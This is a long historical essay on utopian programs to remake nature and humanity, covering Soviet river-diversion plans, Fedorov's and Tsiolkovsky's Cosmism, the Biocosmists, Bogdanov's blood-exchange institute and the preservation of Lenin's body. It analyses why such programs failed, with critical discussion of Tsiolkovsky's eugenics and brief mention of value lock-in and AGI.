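# Utopian programs of total technological transformation and how they failed

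## The programs and the terms for comparing them

Between the 1860s and the 1980s, thinkers and governments in several countries drew up plans to remake nature, society or the human body by scientific means. Many of these plans stayed on paper, but others became state policy, especially in the Soviet Union and in China under Mao Zedong, and some of those led to famines that killed millions. Nikolai Fedorov, the earliest of the Russian authors, was a religious thinker who wanted science to abolish death. The later communist planners were atheists concerned with steel and grain, but they shared his conviction that people could redesign the conditions of their own existence.

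Leon Trotsky, a leader of the Russian Revolution, set out one of the most ambitious versions of that conviction in *Literature and Revolution* (1924). He wrote that in a socialist society man "will change the course of the rivers" and "lay down rules for the oceans". People would decide where mountains stood and where tigers could survive. They would then bring breathing, digestion and reproduction under the control of reason, and apply artificial selection to their own species until the average person reached the level of Aristotle or Goethe.

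Soviet governments spent decades on plans to redirect rivers. The largest would have sent water from Siberia's north-flowing rivers to the deserts of Central Asia. The Christian Science Monitor traced the idea to the 1920s and reported that a decree of December 1978 had ordered full-scale research (*Soviets revive gigantic plan to water Asian deserts with Siberian rivers*). Nobody ever built it. In March 1986, after Soviet writers had campaigned against the project in the state-run press, a senior planning official told reporters that the country could manage without the water "at present" (Los Angeles Times, *Soviets Drop Plan to Divert Northern River Flow*). In November 2026 Uzbekistan's water minister questioned the cost of a Russian proposal to revive the project (Jalolova 2026, *Uzbek Minister Questions Cost of Reviving Soviet Plan to Divert Siberian Rivers*).

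### Terms

Trotsky's vision is an example of a total program, meaning a plan to remake nature, society or human beings as a whole by technical means, toward a stated end. This scope makes a total program harder to judge than a limited project. A government that dams one river to supply one city can judge the dam by whether the city gets its water. Trotsky wanted to rearrange the earth "according to a general industrial and artistic plan", and it is hard to say what result would have counted against him.

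A fixed goal is an end that the people carrying out a program may not question or revise. They may still argue about methods: Trotsky expected people to form parties around rival building schemes and vote on them, but he treated the remaking of the earth as settled. A later example is the program the Soviet Communist Party adopted in October 1961, which promised "communism in the main" by 1980 and set targets per person for food and housing. Fokin, Pivovarov and Brandenberger, in *Building communism by numbers*, argue that the leadership had published a timetable it could not easily revise without admitting failure. When growth slowed in the 1970s, the targets remained in place and left little room for reform. The party printed a new version of the program only in March 1986, as Sandle (2005) records in *Drafting the Third Party Programme, 1952-61*.

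Fear can make a goal as hard to change as embarrassment can. In 1931 Stalin called on the party to "thrash" the "so-called wise men" who talked about realistic plans. The economic historian Mark Harrison notes in *Foundations of the Soviet Command Economy, 1917 to 1941* (2016) that officials and ordinary citizens risked arrest if they cast doubt on the targets.

Error correction means noticing a mistake, reporting it, believing the report and acting on it. If any step fails, the mistake continues. The Soviet leadership completed all four in March 1921, when Lenin replaced the seizure of peasants' surplus grain with a tax in proportion to the harvest. The correction came late. The harvest failed that year, and more than five million people died.

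High modernism is the political scientist James C. Scott's term, in *Seeing Like a State*, for a "muscle-bound" confidence in scientific and technical progress, and especially in the possibility of designing society rationally from above. He saw it as a faith whose followers claimed the prestige of science without its habit of doubt. He found it on the left and on the right, among engineers, architects and heads of state who liked huge dams, large farms and cities on a grid. Brasília, the planned capital of Brazil, is one of his examples.

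Value lock-in is a state in which the values guiding the powerful are very unlikely to change for a very long time. *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) defines the global case more exactly. Before lock-in, powerful actors might end up with any of many different values. Afterwards, for at least millions of years, they all hold values from a much smaller set and are very unlikely to adopt any from outside it. The philosopher Toby Ord had earlier described lock-in as occurring when key aspects of a civilization's future become "almost impossible to change". The 2023 paper avoids Ord's wording because it leaves open whose power to make changes should count, which is awkward if, for example, the beings in charge were built to dislike certain changes. A weakness of the newer definition is that it does not distinguish a rash decision from values that a society has settled on after long thought.

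Past attempts at lock-in have all failed. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich", for example, lasted twelve years. *AGI and Lock-in* warns that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a person, could make lock-in feasible.

### Chronology

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1860s–1903 | Nikolai Fedorov, a Moscow librarian, develops the ideas that make him the founder of Cosmism, a later name for Russian thinkers who wanted humanity to govern nature, defeat death and settle space |
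| 1917 | The Bolsheviks, later the Communist Party, take power in Russia |
| 1921 | Lenin ends grain seizures and lets private trade return |
| 1928 | The first five-year plan begins, and officials start taking grain by force again |
| 1929–1936 | Collectivization brings 90 percent of family farms into collective farms; a famine that begins in 1932 kills around six million people |
| 1949 | The Chinese Communist Party takes power |
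| 1958 | Mao launches the Great Leap Forward, a campaign to industrialize and collectivize China at great speed, and famine follows |
| 1961 | The Soviet party promises communism "in the main" by 1980 |
| 1991 | The Soviet Union collapses |

The date of the first five-year plan is slightly misleading, because a party conference approved the plan only in April 1929, after the period it covered had begun. The plan was to bring up to one in five peasant households into collective farms, a target Stalin exceeded within months.

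### How the one-party states worked

In the Soviet Union a single party held political power, and the state owned nearly all industry. The party set policy and the government carried it out. Ministries ran the factories, while Gosplan, the State Planning Committee, tried to match the goods the leadership wanted with the materials to make them. The party also filled every important post. Stalin, its general secretary from 1922, built up central files on thousands of officials and promoted those who were competent and loyal. The pressure on managers came from the party. They felt little from customers, competitors or lenders, because goods were scarce, the state kept rivals out and subsidies covered losses.

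The arrangement depended on secrecy. Harrison explains that if people had known the facts and who had made each decision, they could have appealed and bargained over every command. Ordinary business facts therefore became state secrets. Every state-owned factory had a department for secrecy and security, and the security police vetted staff and looked for signs of enemies in accidents, delays and missed targets. Managers therefore had reason to keep bad news quiet. Harrison traces the economy's chronic shortage of information to this secrecy.

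Before collectivization, a peasant with his own farm decided what his family would eat and sold the surplus. A collective farm first delivered the food that the state required, and its members shared what was left. Because the procurement quota, the amount of grain that a region had to deliver, came before the villagers' own needs, a bad harvest hurt them before it hurt the army or the towns. From 1931, however, peasants could keep small plots and sell what they grew there.

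The Chinese party copied much of this system. In 1953 it adopted five-year plans and made grain sales to the state compulsory. In 1958 it merged the collective farms into people's communes, typically of several thousand households, which combined farming with local government and fed their members in common dining halls. Mao relied less than Stalin on central ministries and more on mass campaigns led by provincial and local party secretaries.

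### Three kinds of failure

People who say that a total program failed may mean that its goal was wrong, that its means did not work, or that someone saw an error and nobody corrected it. Each of these failures has a different remedy.

The Soviet campaign to "liquidate the kulaks as a class" had a wrong goal. Kulaks were the more prosperous peasants, and the state eventually resettled or imprisoned two million people under a decree of February 1930. The policy did roughly what its planners intended, so better statistics and more honest officials would only have made it more thorough.

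The grain seizures of 1918 to 1920 had a reasonable aim, to feed soldiers and workers, but the means were flawed. Peasants who had to sell below cost, and could buy nothing legally in return, planted less. National output fell by two fifths in 1918 alone. Harrison blames the policy rather than the war mainly because most of the Civil War fighting came later. Scott argues more generally that such means fail because planners suppress informal practices that they cannot replace by decree. Work depends on these practices, but every formal plan leaves them out, which is why employees can nearly halt production just by following the rules to the letter.

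Uncorrected errors are best documented in cases where a senior official warned about them. In 1931 the new minister for industry, Sergo Ordzhonikidze, concluded that Soviet industry was too centralized. He proposed that managers buy their materials on a wholesale market and cover their costs from the payments of satisfied customers. Stalin and his prime minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, did not want to give up control over who got what, and in early 1933 the Politburo, the party's top committee, dismissed Ordzhonikidze's radical advisers. Prime minister Aleksei Kosygin tried a similar reform in 1965, which also failed.

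In agriculture, the same kind of failure killed people. Food prices rose after 1928 as officials stripped the countryside. The rise was a warning, but the leadership blamed it on sabotage and seized more food. When the harvest failed in 1932, they still demanded the grain quotas.

How we classify a case also depends on whose goal we judge it by. Soviet output per head was 50 percent higher in 1940 than in 1913, compared with a rise of a third worldwide, but household consumption barely increased, and its share of national spending fell from four fifths to little more than half. That is a poor result if the goal is to improve how people live. Harrison, however, argues that Stalin wanted military and industrial power, and that the command economy gave it to him. On an index of national power that combines population, industry and armed forces, the Soviet share of the world total rose from 11.6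 to 13.7 percent, the largest gain after Germany's. A critic of the Soviet economy may object to its means or to its goal, and the two objections need different evidence.

### The bias in studying disasters

Scott chose his cases because they failed, and says so in his subtitle, *How Certain Schemes to Improve the Human Condition Have Failed*. He argues that a full-fledged disaster needs four elements together: a state that has simplified society enough to count and control it, a high-modernist ideology, an authoritarian government willing to use force, and a civil society too weak to resist. He may well be right, but his cases cannot show how dangerous any one element is, because they leave out the programs that had it and turned out well.

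Suppose, for illustration, that governments launch 100 ambitious programs, 10 end in disaster, and highly confident planners ran all 10. If such planners also ran 80 of the other 90, then 10 of their 90 programs ended in disaster, or 11 percent, barely above the 10 percent for all programs. If they ran only 10 of the others, their disaster rate is 10 out of 20, or 50 percent. Someone who studies only the 10 disasters sees the same evidence in both cases.

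Scott does not oppose all planning. He allows that high modernism could spur reform in parliamentary societies, where planners had to negotiate with organized citizens. The Tennessee Valley Authority, the regional development agency he calls the high-modernist experiment of the United States, might have tested this claim, but he cut the chapter on it to shorten the book.

Looking only at disasters also distorts the picture of the Soviet Union. Life expectancy at birth in Russia was around 30 years in 1897 and had passed 40 by 1940, partly because of public health campaigns. The leadership also learned from some mistakes. After 1931, for instance, it retreated in stages from the idea of an economy without money. None of this excuses the famine, but anyone who claims that total programs cannot correct themselves has to explain these facts.

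The comparison must therefore include successful programs. The worldwide campaign that had ended smallpox by 1980 also had confident planners and an all-or-nothing goal, so neither feature alone can explain the famines. The comparison should also include programs that were stopped in time. The Siberian river diversion is easy to overlook because it has no death toll, but it may provide better evidence than the famines do about how a state comes to abandon a plan.

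## Cosmism and its goal of abolishing death

Nikolai Fedorov wanted humanity to use science to bring back every person who had ever died. He called this project the common task and argued that nobody had the right to opt out. No government ever adopted his program, so there are no results to judge it by.

Fedorov taught in provincial schools before he became a librarian in Moscow, where visitors including Leo Tolstoy and the philosopher Vladimir Solovyov debated with him after working hours. He gave his salary to the poor and published almost nothing. Medzibrodszky (2014), in *N. F. Fedorov's Place in Russian Intellectual History*, quotes a note that one of Fedorov's disciples believed was a childhood memory. It describes the black bread that peasants ate in a year of famine, and a child's horror at learning that people shoot each other in war. After Fedorov's death, two disciples printed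 his papers as *The Philosophy of the Common Task* and gave copies away.

### From death to duty

Fedorov's argument begins with famine. *Out of the Cemetery of the Earth, a Resurrective Commons* (Chepurin and Dubilet, 2023) places his main work in the context of the great droughts of the late 1870s and the years around 1890. Fedorov thought that people starved because they left the rain and the harvest to blind, uncaring nature. He likewise saw death as "merely the result or manifestation of our infantilism" (translation quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nikolai Fedorovich Fedorov*), rather than a law people had to accept, because he believed humanity had not yet grown up enough to run the world it lived in.

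Fedorov thought that children owe their parents a debt, because they receive life from them and then take their place. In his view, the modern idea of progress made this worse by teaching each generation to look down on the one before. "Progress is true hell," he wrote. He believed that children could repay the debt only by bringing their dead fathers back to life, because mourning preserves only a memory of them.

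In *The Question of Brotherhood, or Kinship*, his main work, Fedorov turned this into a demand on science. Scholars already practiced a kind of resurrection in thought when they pieced together the past from bones, fossils and documents. Fedorov compared their museums to cemeteries. He wrote that an accurate picture of the world would show a universal procession toward death, and that only someone with neither heart nor will could look at it without trying to help. Knowledge therefore had to become action. He also made raising the dead the standard of proof, because people could be fully certain of what had existed only once they had re-created it.

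Fedorov believed that everyone alive owes a debt to the dead, because everyone descends from them. He blamed the hostility between nations and classes on their forgetting their common ancestors, and he held that the living could unite only by working to bring all the dead back to life. Medzibrodszky points out that Russian distinguishes *voskresenie*, a resurrection that happens to the dead, from *voskreshenie*, one that somebody carries out. Fedorov, an Orthodox Christian, meant the latter and did not think believers should wait for a miracle.

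One objection to this reasoning is that a debt binds us only if we can settle it, and Fedorov had no method for raising the dead. He replied that the impossibility of paradise was a dogma of the educated. This reply leaves skeptics to prove that resurrection is impossible, which no number of failed attempts could do. Another objection is that it is unclear who would come back. Fedorov proposed to collect the particles of disintegrated bodies, but an atom from one man's body can pass through soil and grain into his great-grandson's. If both men need that atom, science cannot rebuild both from their own matter. If any similar atom will do, the result may be only a copy, which would not settle a debt to a particular father.

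### Armies, weather and space

In 1891, during a famine in Russia, Fedorov learned of American attempts to bring rain by setting off explosives. He concluded that armies had a better use than fighting. According to the Christian Transhumanist Association's notes on *The Russian Cosmists*, a 2012 book by George Young, he reasoned that humanity already serves one goal, war, and only has to change direction. States had conscripted, drilled and armed millions of men, who could point their guns upward to influence the weather instead of killing each other. Brylina (2019), in *N.F. Fedorov philosophy of nature regulation and modernity*, treats this peaceful use of armies as one reason to remember him today.

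The historian Asif Siddiqi describes the later stages of Fedorov's plan in *Tsiolkovskii and the Invention of 'Russian Cosmism'* (2016). Fedorov wanted to steer the Earth through space like a ship and then settle the Moon, the planets and the stars. He believed that particles of the dead had scattered through the universe, so people would have to travel to recover them. People would also need more room, because the Earth could not hold every generation at once, even if births stopped once death did, as he expected. Fedorov cited the economist Thomas Malthus, who had warned that population would outgrow the food supply, and wrote that refusing to go into space meant refusing to solve Malthus's problem.

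A government could have tested parts of this plan, such as using gunfire to bring rain, but a failed trial would have discredited only the guns. Fedorov gave no date by which the dead should have returned, so he could not miss a deadline as the Soviet party did in 1980. *Uncommon Tasks*, an essay in The Latecomer, makes a related argument that Christians can be relaxed about the route and the delay because they decided long ago how history ends, whereas a Marxist would despair on learning that communism was ten thousand years away.

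### A task that nobody may decline

In a passage that appears in the Mormon Transhumanist Association's *Non-Mormons on Transfiguration and Resurrection*, Fedorov called taking part in the common task "the duty of all, without exception". The task included giving people who were unable to work the abilities they lacked, rather than only supporting them. Fedorov also wanted to keep people from setting "any goal for ourselves that is not the common task of all".

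Fedorov put the common task ahead of other causes. Chepurin and Dubilet show that he shared much of the socialists' anger at the eviction of peasants from the land but thought their question was too small. He believed poverty would last as long as death did, so the division between rich and poor mattered less than the one between the living and the dead. He complained that until people took up the common task, they would use up their strength in parties and struggle over social questions.

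Fedorov announced that the time of disputes was ending, because people can argue forever about a doctrine but much less about a duty to their parents. He welcomed doubters who resembled the apostle Thomas, who loved Jesus and longed to see him alive. The sight of the risen Christ satisfied Thomas, and the sight of the risen dead would satisfy his successors. Fedorov considered anyone who sided with ignorance against the rule of reason over nature an obscurantist. He thus treated a critic as either a friend who still needed convincing or an enemy of knowledge. The common task was a fixed goal because he left no room for a critic with a good objection.

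Scholars disagree about how sinister Fedorov's common task is. Siddiqi thinks it can be read as "distinctly totalitarian", since it explicitly rejects choice. Stepanova criticizes it for eliminating liberty and replacing the individual with an average category, "the son of men". Chepurin and Dubilet defend Fedorov against the political theorist Sergei Prozorov, who treats him partly as a precursor of Stalinism. They argue that modern states improve some lives at the expense of others, while Fedorov refused to abandon anyone, including the dead. Fedorov's words give them some support. He wanted a union held together by feeling, without force, and he denied that a society was adult if it needed surveillance and punishment.

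Although the defense shows that Fedorov did not want a police state, it leaves open what would happen to someone who refused to help raise the dead. Fedorov only hoped that no one would oppose universal salvation. If humanity failed to unite, he expected God to raise the dead without its help, save the elect and condemn the rest to eternal punishment. "I believe this literally," he wrote. On this view, anyone who refuses puts everyone else in danger of hell, so a ruler who shared the belief would have a powerful reason to use force, whatever Fedorov himself preferred.

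### Which humanity to raise

Solovyov at first accepted Fedorov's project "unconditionally", according to Sarah Young's *Russian Thought Lecture 9* (2013). In a later letter to Fedorov, he objected that returning the dead to bodily life could not be the goal in itself, because people in their present condition try to devour one another. He argued that resurrecting humanity at the stage of cannibalism would be neither possible nor desirable, and that people had to become better before they became immortal. His objection is even stronger given that the dead include tyrants, many of whom were removed only by death.

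Fedorov had a good reply. He thought the work of resurrection would itself bring about moral improvement, so the improvement could not come first. Personal perfection was possible "only within general perfection", and people who spent their lives restoring others would stop being cannibals in the process. The resurrected would need help too, but the common task already included giving people what they lacked. Resurrecting only the good would also require the living to judge their ancestors, which he criticized believers in progress for doing. He preferred a salvation that included everyone to one in which the righteous watched sinners suffer.

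That is a strong case against choosing which of the dead to resurrect, but it does not fully answer Solovyov's worry about the order of events. Nothing in Fedorov's plan ensures that people will become kinder as fast as they become more powerful. If the technique arrived early, its owners could make themselves immortal without first having to become better people.

### Tsiolkovsky's ethics of atoms

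Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, a schoolteacher in the provincial town of Kaluga, published calculations in 1903 showing that liquid-fuel rockets could reach space. He wrote far more philosophy than rocket science. The foreword to *Mirages of the Future Social Order* (2021), a Russian collection of his essays, describes his aim as developing humanity endlessly and rescuing it after the Earth's resources run out and the Sun cools. He thought people in space would evolve into an immortal species that lived on sunlight.

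Tsiolkovsky based his ethics on a theory of matter. He believed that everything consists of "atoms of ether" and that each atom is alive. While an atom is part of a rock, it has no memory or sense of time, so it does not notice the interval between lives. When it enters a living body, it shares that body's experience. He concluded that the atom experiences its separate lives as one uninterrupted life, and that death is therefore an illusion.

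Tsiolkovsky reasoned that an atom in a happy person today may later belong to a sick animal, so every atom has a selfish interest in there being no miserable creatures anywhere. He called this position rational egoism. It resembles a familiar and rather humane moral test that judges a society by whether we would be willing to live any of the lives in it. Tsiolkovsky concluded that we should get rid of the worst lives, whereas most people who apply the test conclude that we should improve them.

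He called for exterminating imperfect plants and animals, and in a 1928 booklet he called for a "battle against the procreation of defective people and animals". In an essay he finished in 1918, he wrote that he did not want to live the life of "the lowest races", and that the good of every atom, "even the atom of a Papuan", required those races to die out.

The ranking of races is part of the problem. Siddiqi connects it to eugenics, the movement to improve human heredity by controlling who has children, which was then fashionable in Western Europe and America. But the conclusion would be alarming even without the racism, because Tsiolkovsky could still apply it to anyone he thought was suffering or defective. The deeper problem is that his theory values atoms rather than people. If a person is only a temporary container for atoms, destroying that person wrongs nobody, provided the atoms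 move on to a better container. Siddiqi suggests that the same belief explains why Tsiolkovsky showed so little sorrow when several of his children died young.

A mistake in such a policy cannot be corrected, because the policy removes the people best placed to report that their lives are worth living. Fedorov also wanted to remake the species, but he proposed to give the disabled the abilities they lacked and to resurrect the dead. Both men hoped to end suffering, but Fedorov wanted to do so without eliminating the people who suffered.

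### How much influence they had

Popular accounts often trace Sputnik and the first human spaceflight back to Fedorov through Tsiolkovsky. Mikhail Epstein's *Cosmism* (2021), an entry on the site Filosofia, calls Fedorov the teacher of Tsiolkovsky and claims that his ideas "implicitly motivated" Soviet space exploration. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy also says that Fedorov mentored the young Tsiolkovsky at the library.

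Siddiqi checked the manuscripts and found almost nothing to support the story. Tsiolkovsky's published autobiography reports that he met Fedorov as a teenager in a Moscow library. In the handwritten original, he says only that he noticed Fedorov, and strongly implies that they never spoke. He mentions Fedorov nowhere else in his writings. In 1911 he named the novelist Jules Verne as the source of his idea of using rockets for space travel. An early biographer who knew Tsiolkovsky well wrote that he learned of Fedorov's philosophy as an adult, from magazine articles.

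The evidence that Fedorov's ideas reached later space enthusiasts and engineers is just as weak. The first volume of his papers had a print run of only 480 copies, and Siddiqi found no space enthusiast of the 1920s who drew on them. The engineers of the space program admired Tsiolkovsky for his mathematics. Valentin Glushko, who designed the engines that carried Yuri Gagarin into orbit, credited a popular science book by Yakov Perelman. In the 1990s, veterans of the program published hundreds of memoirs, many of them highly critical of Stalin and Marxism, and none contains any hint of a mystical motive. Silence is weaker evidence than a denial, but by then the writers had little reason to hide an interest in religion or immortality. No document could confirm or rule out the kind of influence Epstein describes with the word "implicitly".

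Siddiqi accepts that Fedorov had some influence. Small circles of followers kept his ideas going in the 1920s, the Biocosmists campaigned for immortality in similar terms, and the writer Maxim Gorky repeated one of his sayings to Mikhail Kalinin, the nominal head of state. Siddiqi also accepts that mystical ideas deeply influenced Tsiolkovsky. But he argues that such ideas accompanied the Soviet effort to reach space and did not cause it.

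The idea of a Cosmist movement came after Fedorov and Tsiolkovsky, neither of whom used the term. "Russian Cosmism" began to circulate around 1970, and late in that decade scholars led by Svetlana Semenova adopted it to give Fedorov a place in Russian philosophy. In the 1990s a large literature grouped him with other thinkers whose writings sounded similar. Some of its contributors hoped that Cosmism would revive Russia's national spirit after the Soviet collapse. Medzibrodszky considers the label too new and too vague to help place Fedorov historically.

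The label "Cosmist" can hide differences between the thinkers it covers, as the case of Vladimir Vernadsky shows. Vernadsky was a geochemist who studied how living things change the chemistry of the planet. With the French thinkers Édouard Le Roy and Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, he developed the idea of the noosphere, a stage of the Earth's history in which human thought becomes a geological force. Epstein ranks him third among the Cosmists, yet Vernadsky had no plan to raise the dead, and according to Siddiqi he probably never heard of Fedorov. He shared with Fedorov and the Bolsheviks a belief in mastering nature, but that belief was common among technically minded people of the period. Cosmism therefore should not be treated as the source of Soviet planning, since planners could set out to redirect rivers without having read any Cosmist work.

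### The disputed link to artificial intelligence

In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres make a similar argument about the ancestry of AI. They ask why so many people in the field treat building AGI as an unquestioned goal, and answer that the motive comes from a family of movements rooted in twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics. The acronym stands for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, Cosmism, Rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. The first four look forward to technologies that would transform human beings or create greater minds. The other three are concerned with clear reasoning, effective charity and the far future.

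The Cosmism in this list is mainly a recent one. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who helped popularize the term AGI, published *A Cosmist Manifesto* in 2010 and took the old name because he liked the earlier Cosmists' views. His choice connects the name to AI research, but it doesn't show that he learned anything from them. The Mormon Transhumanist Association's *Nikolay Fyodorov* calls Cosmism "a direct precursor to modern transhumanism", but this too is better evidence that the two are similar than that one came from the other.

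Critics of the thesis have mainly objected to its grouping of different movements. James Hughes and Eli Sennesh, replying in 2023 to an earlier version, compared it to a conspiracy theory and pointed out that many believers in radical technology have been on the political left. Ozy Brennan argued in the magazine *Asterisk* in 2024 that the label lumps together groups with quite different aims. Gebru and Torres can fairly answer that movements may disagree and still share members, funders and assumptions. But that answer supports a claim about a present-day social network, which is easier to document than a line of descent from the eugenicists.

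Genovese, in *The Enchanted Biopolitics of Dark Cosmism*, writes that Fedorov's ideas motivate much of today's technology business, yet he also disclaims any direct connection between Fedorov and American capitalists. Instead he traces a line from Vernadsky to the Soviet historian Lev Gumilyov, then to the Russian nationalist Alexander Dugin, and finally, through "affinities", to far-right writers with readers in Silicon Valley. The ideas change at each step, and the last steps depend on likeness and acquaintance. Genovese is also careless about recent history. He calls the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky the spiritual founder of effective altruism, but that movement took shape around philosophers at Oxford.

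Fedorov's influence is best documented in cryonics, the practice of freezing the dead. In 1995 the magazine *Cryonics* printed an article by M. Soloviov, who was promoting the practice in the former Soviet Union and acknowledged Fedorov's influence. The evidence that Fedorov influenced AI is much weaker. Eugenics is a more plausible part of the lineage than Cosmism, because transhumanism took its name from Julian Huxley, a British biologist and prominent eugenicist. Tsiolkovsky may resemble later Western writers on human enhancement because he, too, borrowed from Western eugenics.

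Proving where the goal of building AGI came from would not show that the goal is wrong. Francis Galton and Karl Pearson, two founders of eugenics, developed the statistics of correlation, which scientists of every political view still use. Gebru and Torres also argue, without relying on history, that engineers can test a system with a specific purpose but cannot properly test the safety of one whose purpose nobody has defined.

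## Soviet laboratory attempts to defeat aging and death

After the revolution of 1917, some Russians hoped that a society able to abolish private property could also abolish death. The Biocosmists, a small group of anarchist writers, publicly demanded this. Two physicians, Alexander Bogdanov and Alexander Bogomolets, worked on the more modest problem of aging and persuaded the state to pay for their work.

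### The Biocosmists

In a 1922 manifesto quoted in ArtReview's *Russian Cosmism* (2018), the Biocosmists named two "essential and real rights of man": the right to exist, by which they meant immortality, resurrection and rejuvenation, and the freedom to move in cosmic space.

Their founder, Svyatogor, explained the reasoning in twelve tenets in *Our Affirmations* (published in English in 2015). He thought the fear of death made people timid and false, and also lay behind private property and class conflict. He considered attachment to a hometown, nation or race the second root of evil, and found even internationalism narrow by the standards of the universe. He wanted resurrection partly as insurance, since an immortal could still die in an accident. He rejected religion entirely. According to *The Immortality of Man and Bodily Transformations*, the group rejected Fedorov's philosophy as a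 "doctrine of fathers" and looked to suspended animation and changes to the body instead.

Svyatogor wrote that the ultimate goal determined what was ethical, and that he was not troubled by the possibility of serious mistakes because a person with great aims and firm resolve always wins eventually. By that reasoning, no failure could count against the goal. But the Biocosmists wrote poems and gave lectures, so their ideas put no patients at risk.

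The Soviet state executed at least one advocate of immortality, the poet Alexander Yaroslavsky. Police arrested him in June 1928 for discrediting the Soviet Union in the foreign and émigré press, according to Iofe Center's *Yaroslavsky Alexander Borisovich*. The charge had nothing to do with immortality. He received five years in the Solovetsky camp, tried to escape, and was executed under a second sentence no later than December 10, 1930.

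### Bogdanov's theory of shared blood

Bogdanov trained as a psychiatrist, wrote on economics and philosophy, and was once Lenin's rival for the leadership of the Bolsheviks. He left the party in 1909. In his novel *Red Star* (1908), Martians stay vigorous into great old age by exchanging blood. An apparatus joins two people's blood vessels by a double connection, so that each gives and receives blood at the same time. The older partner gains strength, and the younger one gets whatever his own blood lacks. A Martian tells a visitor from Earth that human doctors already know how to transfuse blood but do it only as charity. He suspects that individualism keeps them from imagining that two lives could merge.

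Bogdanov later called this idea physiological collectivism. In *"Physiological collectivism" of Alexander Bogdanov* (2020), the historian Alla Morozova treats it as the practical side of his politics, since he expected people in a future society to share their bodily strength as well as their work. He argued that replacing as little as a tenth of a person's blood with healthy blood could change how the whole body worked for a long time. He expected blood exchanges to increase people's abilities and to slow or stop the decline of old age.

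Bogdanov presented these benefits as possibilities that experiments would have to check, which was more cautious than anything Svyatogor wrote. But he thought the most serious obstacle was psychological. An individualist, he said, feels disgust at mixing with someone else's life and mistakes it for a loss of self. This let Bogdanov attribute any refusal of an exchange to individualism, even if the person was simply worried about infection.

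The *SF Encyclopedia* entry on Alexander Bogdanov says he was clearly exploring the possibility of immortality. Morozova sides with a scholar who denies that Bogdanov ever promised eternal life, and his fiction supports her. In his 1914 story *Immortality Day*, a chemist who has lived for a thousand years finds endless life intolerable.

### The transfusion institute

Bogdanov bought instruments and reagents on a trip to England in 1921 and began to exchange blood with people he knew, including his wife, a doctor he had served with in the war, an obstetrician and several students. New Humanist's *From Soviet scientists to tech moguls* also lists Lenin's sister. The first operations took place at home, and in 1924 the group moved to a private hospital.

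The government had little reason to trust Bogdanov, because the police had arrested him in 1923 on suspicion of belonging to an underground opposition group. But rejuvenation was popular. Prison, exile and overwork had damaged the health of many leading Bolsheviks, and doctors were diagnosing many officials with what they called Soviet exhaustion. Late in 1925, Bogdanov and the health commissar, Nikolai Semashko, proposed a transfusion institute. Stalin asked Bogdanov to organize it and promised him whatever he needed for systematic research. The institute opened the next year in a merchant's mansion in Moscow.

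Historians have suggested that Stalin supported Bogdanov's institute because he wanted a blood service for the army, or the backing of Bogdanov's admirers in the party. Morozova finds these explanations unconvincing and thinks the leadership wanted to steer Bogdanov's energy away from politics. If so, the state could fund the institute without believing his theory, and had no pressing reason to test it.

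The evidence that blood exchanges worked was mostly impressions. *Alexander A. Bogdanov*, a history by the National Medical Research Center for Hematology, the modern successor to his institute, says that Bogdanov had eleven transfusions before 1928, five of them of 900 milliliters, and considered the effect quite satisfactory. Drawing on a biography by the historian Nikolai Krementsov, the blogger bheater writes in *This cruel planet is my home from now on* that Bogdanov reportedly looked seven to ten years younger, stopped going bald and saw better. These are weak measures, because he and his friends knew about the treatment and wanted it to succeed. He needed to compare his patients with similar people who went through the same operation but got their own blood back, and he apparently never did.

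Outside checks also seem to have been weak. Framar, a Bulgarian health site and not a strong source, reports that he hired his earlier helpers instead of established researchers, kept the institute's reports confidential and answered only to the commissar. In January 1928 he drafted a letter of resignation but never formally submitted it. He wrote it because administrators who belonged to the party were obstructing him, though nothing suggests that they questioned his science.

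### The twelfth exchange

In March 1928 a group of students volunteered for blood exchanges, hoping for more energy for their exams. The doctors turned down one of them, 21-year-old Lev Koldomasov, because he had inactive tuberculosis and had had malaria. Bogdanov then offered to exchange blood with him. Bogdanov believed he was immune to tuberculosis and could pass the immunity on.

Bogdanov and Koldomasov exchanged nearly a liter of blood on March 24. Three hours later both men showed signs that their red blood cells were breaking down. Koldomasov recovered and lived for more than fifty years. Bogdanov dictated notes on his own symptoms, refused treatment in the interests of science, and died two weeks later of kidney failure.

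Bheater blames the student's malaria and tuberculosis for Bogdanov's collapse, but neither disease would normally cause a collapse within three hours. Morozova reports that modern physicians suspect a mismatch in the Rh factor, a blood marker unknown in 1928, when doctors could test only for the main blood groups. A person without the marker can usually tolerate a first transfusion of blood that has it, but may then form antibodies that attack such blood the next time. If this diagnosis is right, Bogdanov's earlier transfusions may have made the twelfth one deadly, even as he counted each success as a sign of safety. The diagnosis is only a reconstruction, and the National Medical Research Center for Hematology still calls the cause unclear.

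Rumors of suicide and poisoning followed Bogdanov's death, and the authorities never published the results of their investigation. At the memorial, the party leader Nikolai Bukharin publicly praised him as a fanatic and said that only philistines feared the word. Within a week of his death, the government named the institute after him.

By then the institute had carried out around 400 transfusions, including both exchanges and ordinary treatment. It also prepared standard sera for blood typing, trained doctors and recruited donors. Its staff later tried blood from corpses and had given 52 such transfusions by 1935, according to the National Medical Research Center for Hematology. In related tests, Soviet researchers had drained dogs of most of their blood until salt solution could no longer save them. Every dog that then received blood from a corpse recovered.

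Krementsov gives Bogdanov little credit for the national transfusion service. In his view, Bogdanov founded the institute almost by accident, and other people made it the center of that service. Andrei Vorobyov, who directed its successor for over two decades, replies that Bogdanov created the first institute of its kind in the world. Both can be right, because an institute can outlast the theory that led its founder to create it. Transfusion for blood loss was easier to develop than rejuvenation because doctors could see within hours whether a patient had survived.

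### Lenin's body

Some later accounts connect Bogdanov with a plan to revive Lenin. SF Encyclopedia repeats a rumor that he received Lenin's brain to study and hoped to bring him back to life. The better-documented history of Lenin's body suggests a different purpose.

When Lenin died in January 1924, his successors planned a burial, and his widow publicly asked people not to venerate him (PBS's *How the quest to preserve Lenin's body helps the living*). But crowds kept coming to see him, and the cold preserved his body. Leonid Krasin, the trade minister, got permission to buy freezing equipment in Germany, but in early March two scientists proposed embalming instead, according to The Moscow Times' *In the Flesh*. Posle's *Why Isn't Lenin Buried?* says that the commission was leaning toward burial until one of the two scientists, the anatomist Vladimir Vorobyov, offered to do the embalming.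 On March 25, the party announced that it would preserve the body.

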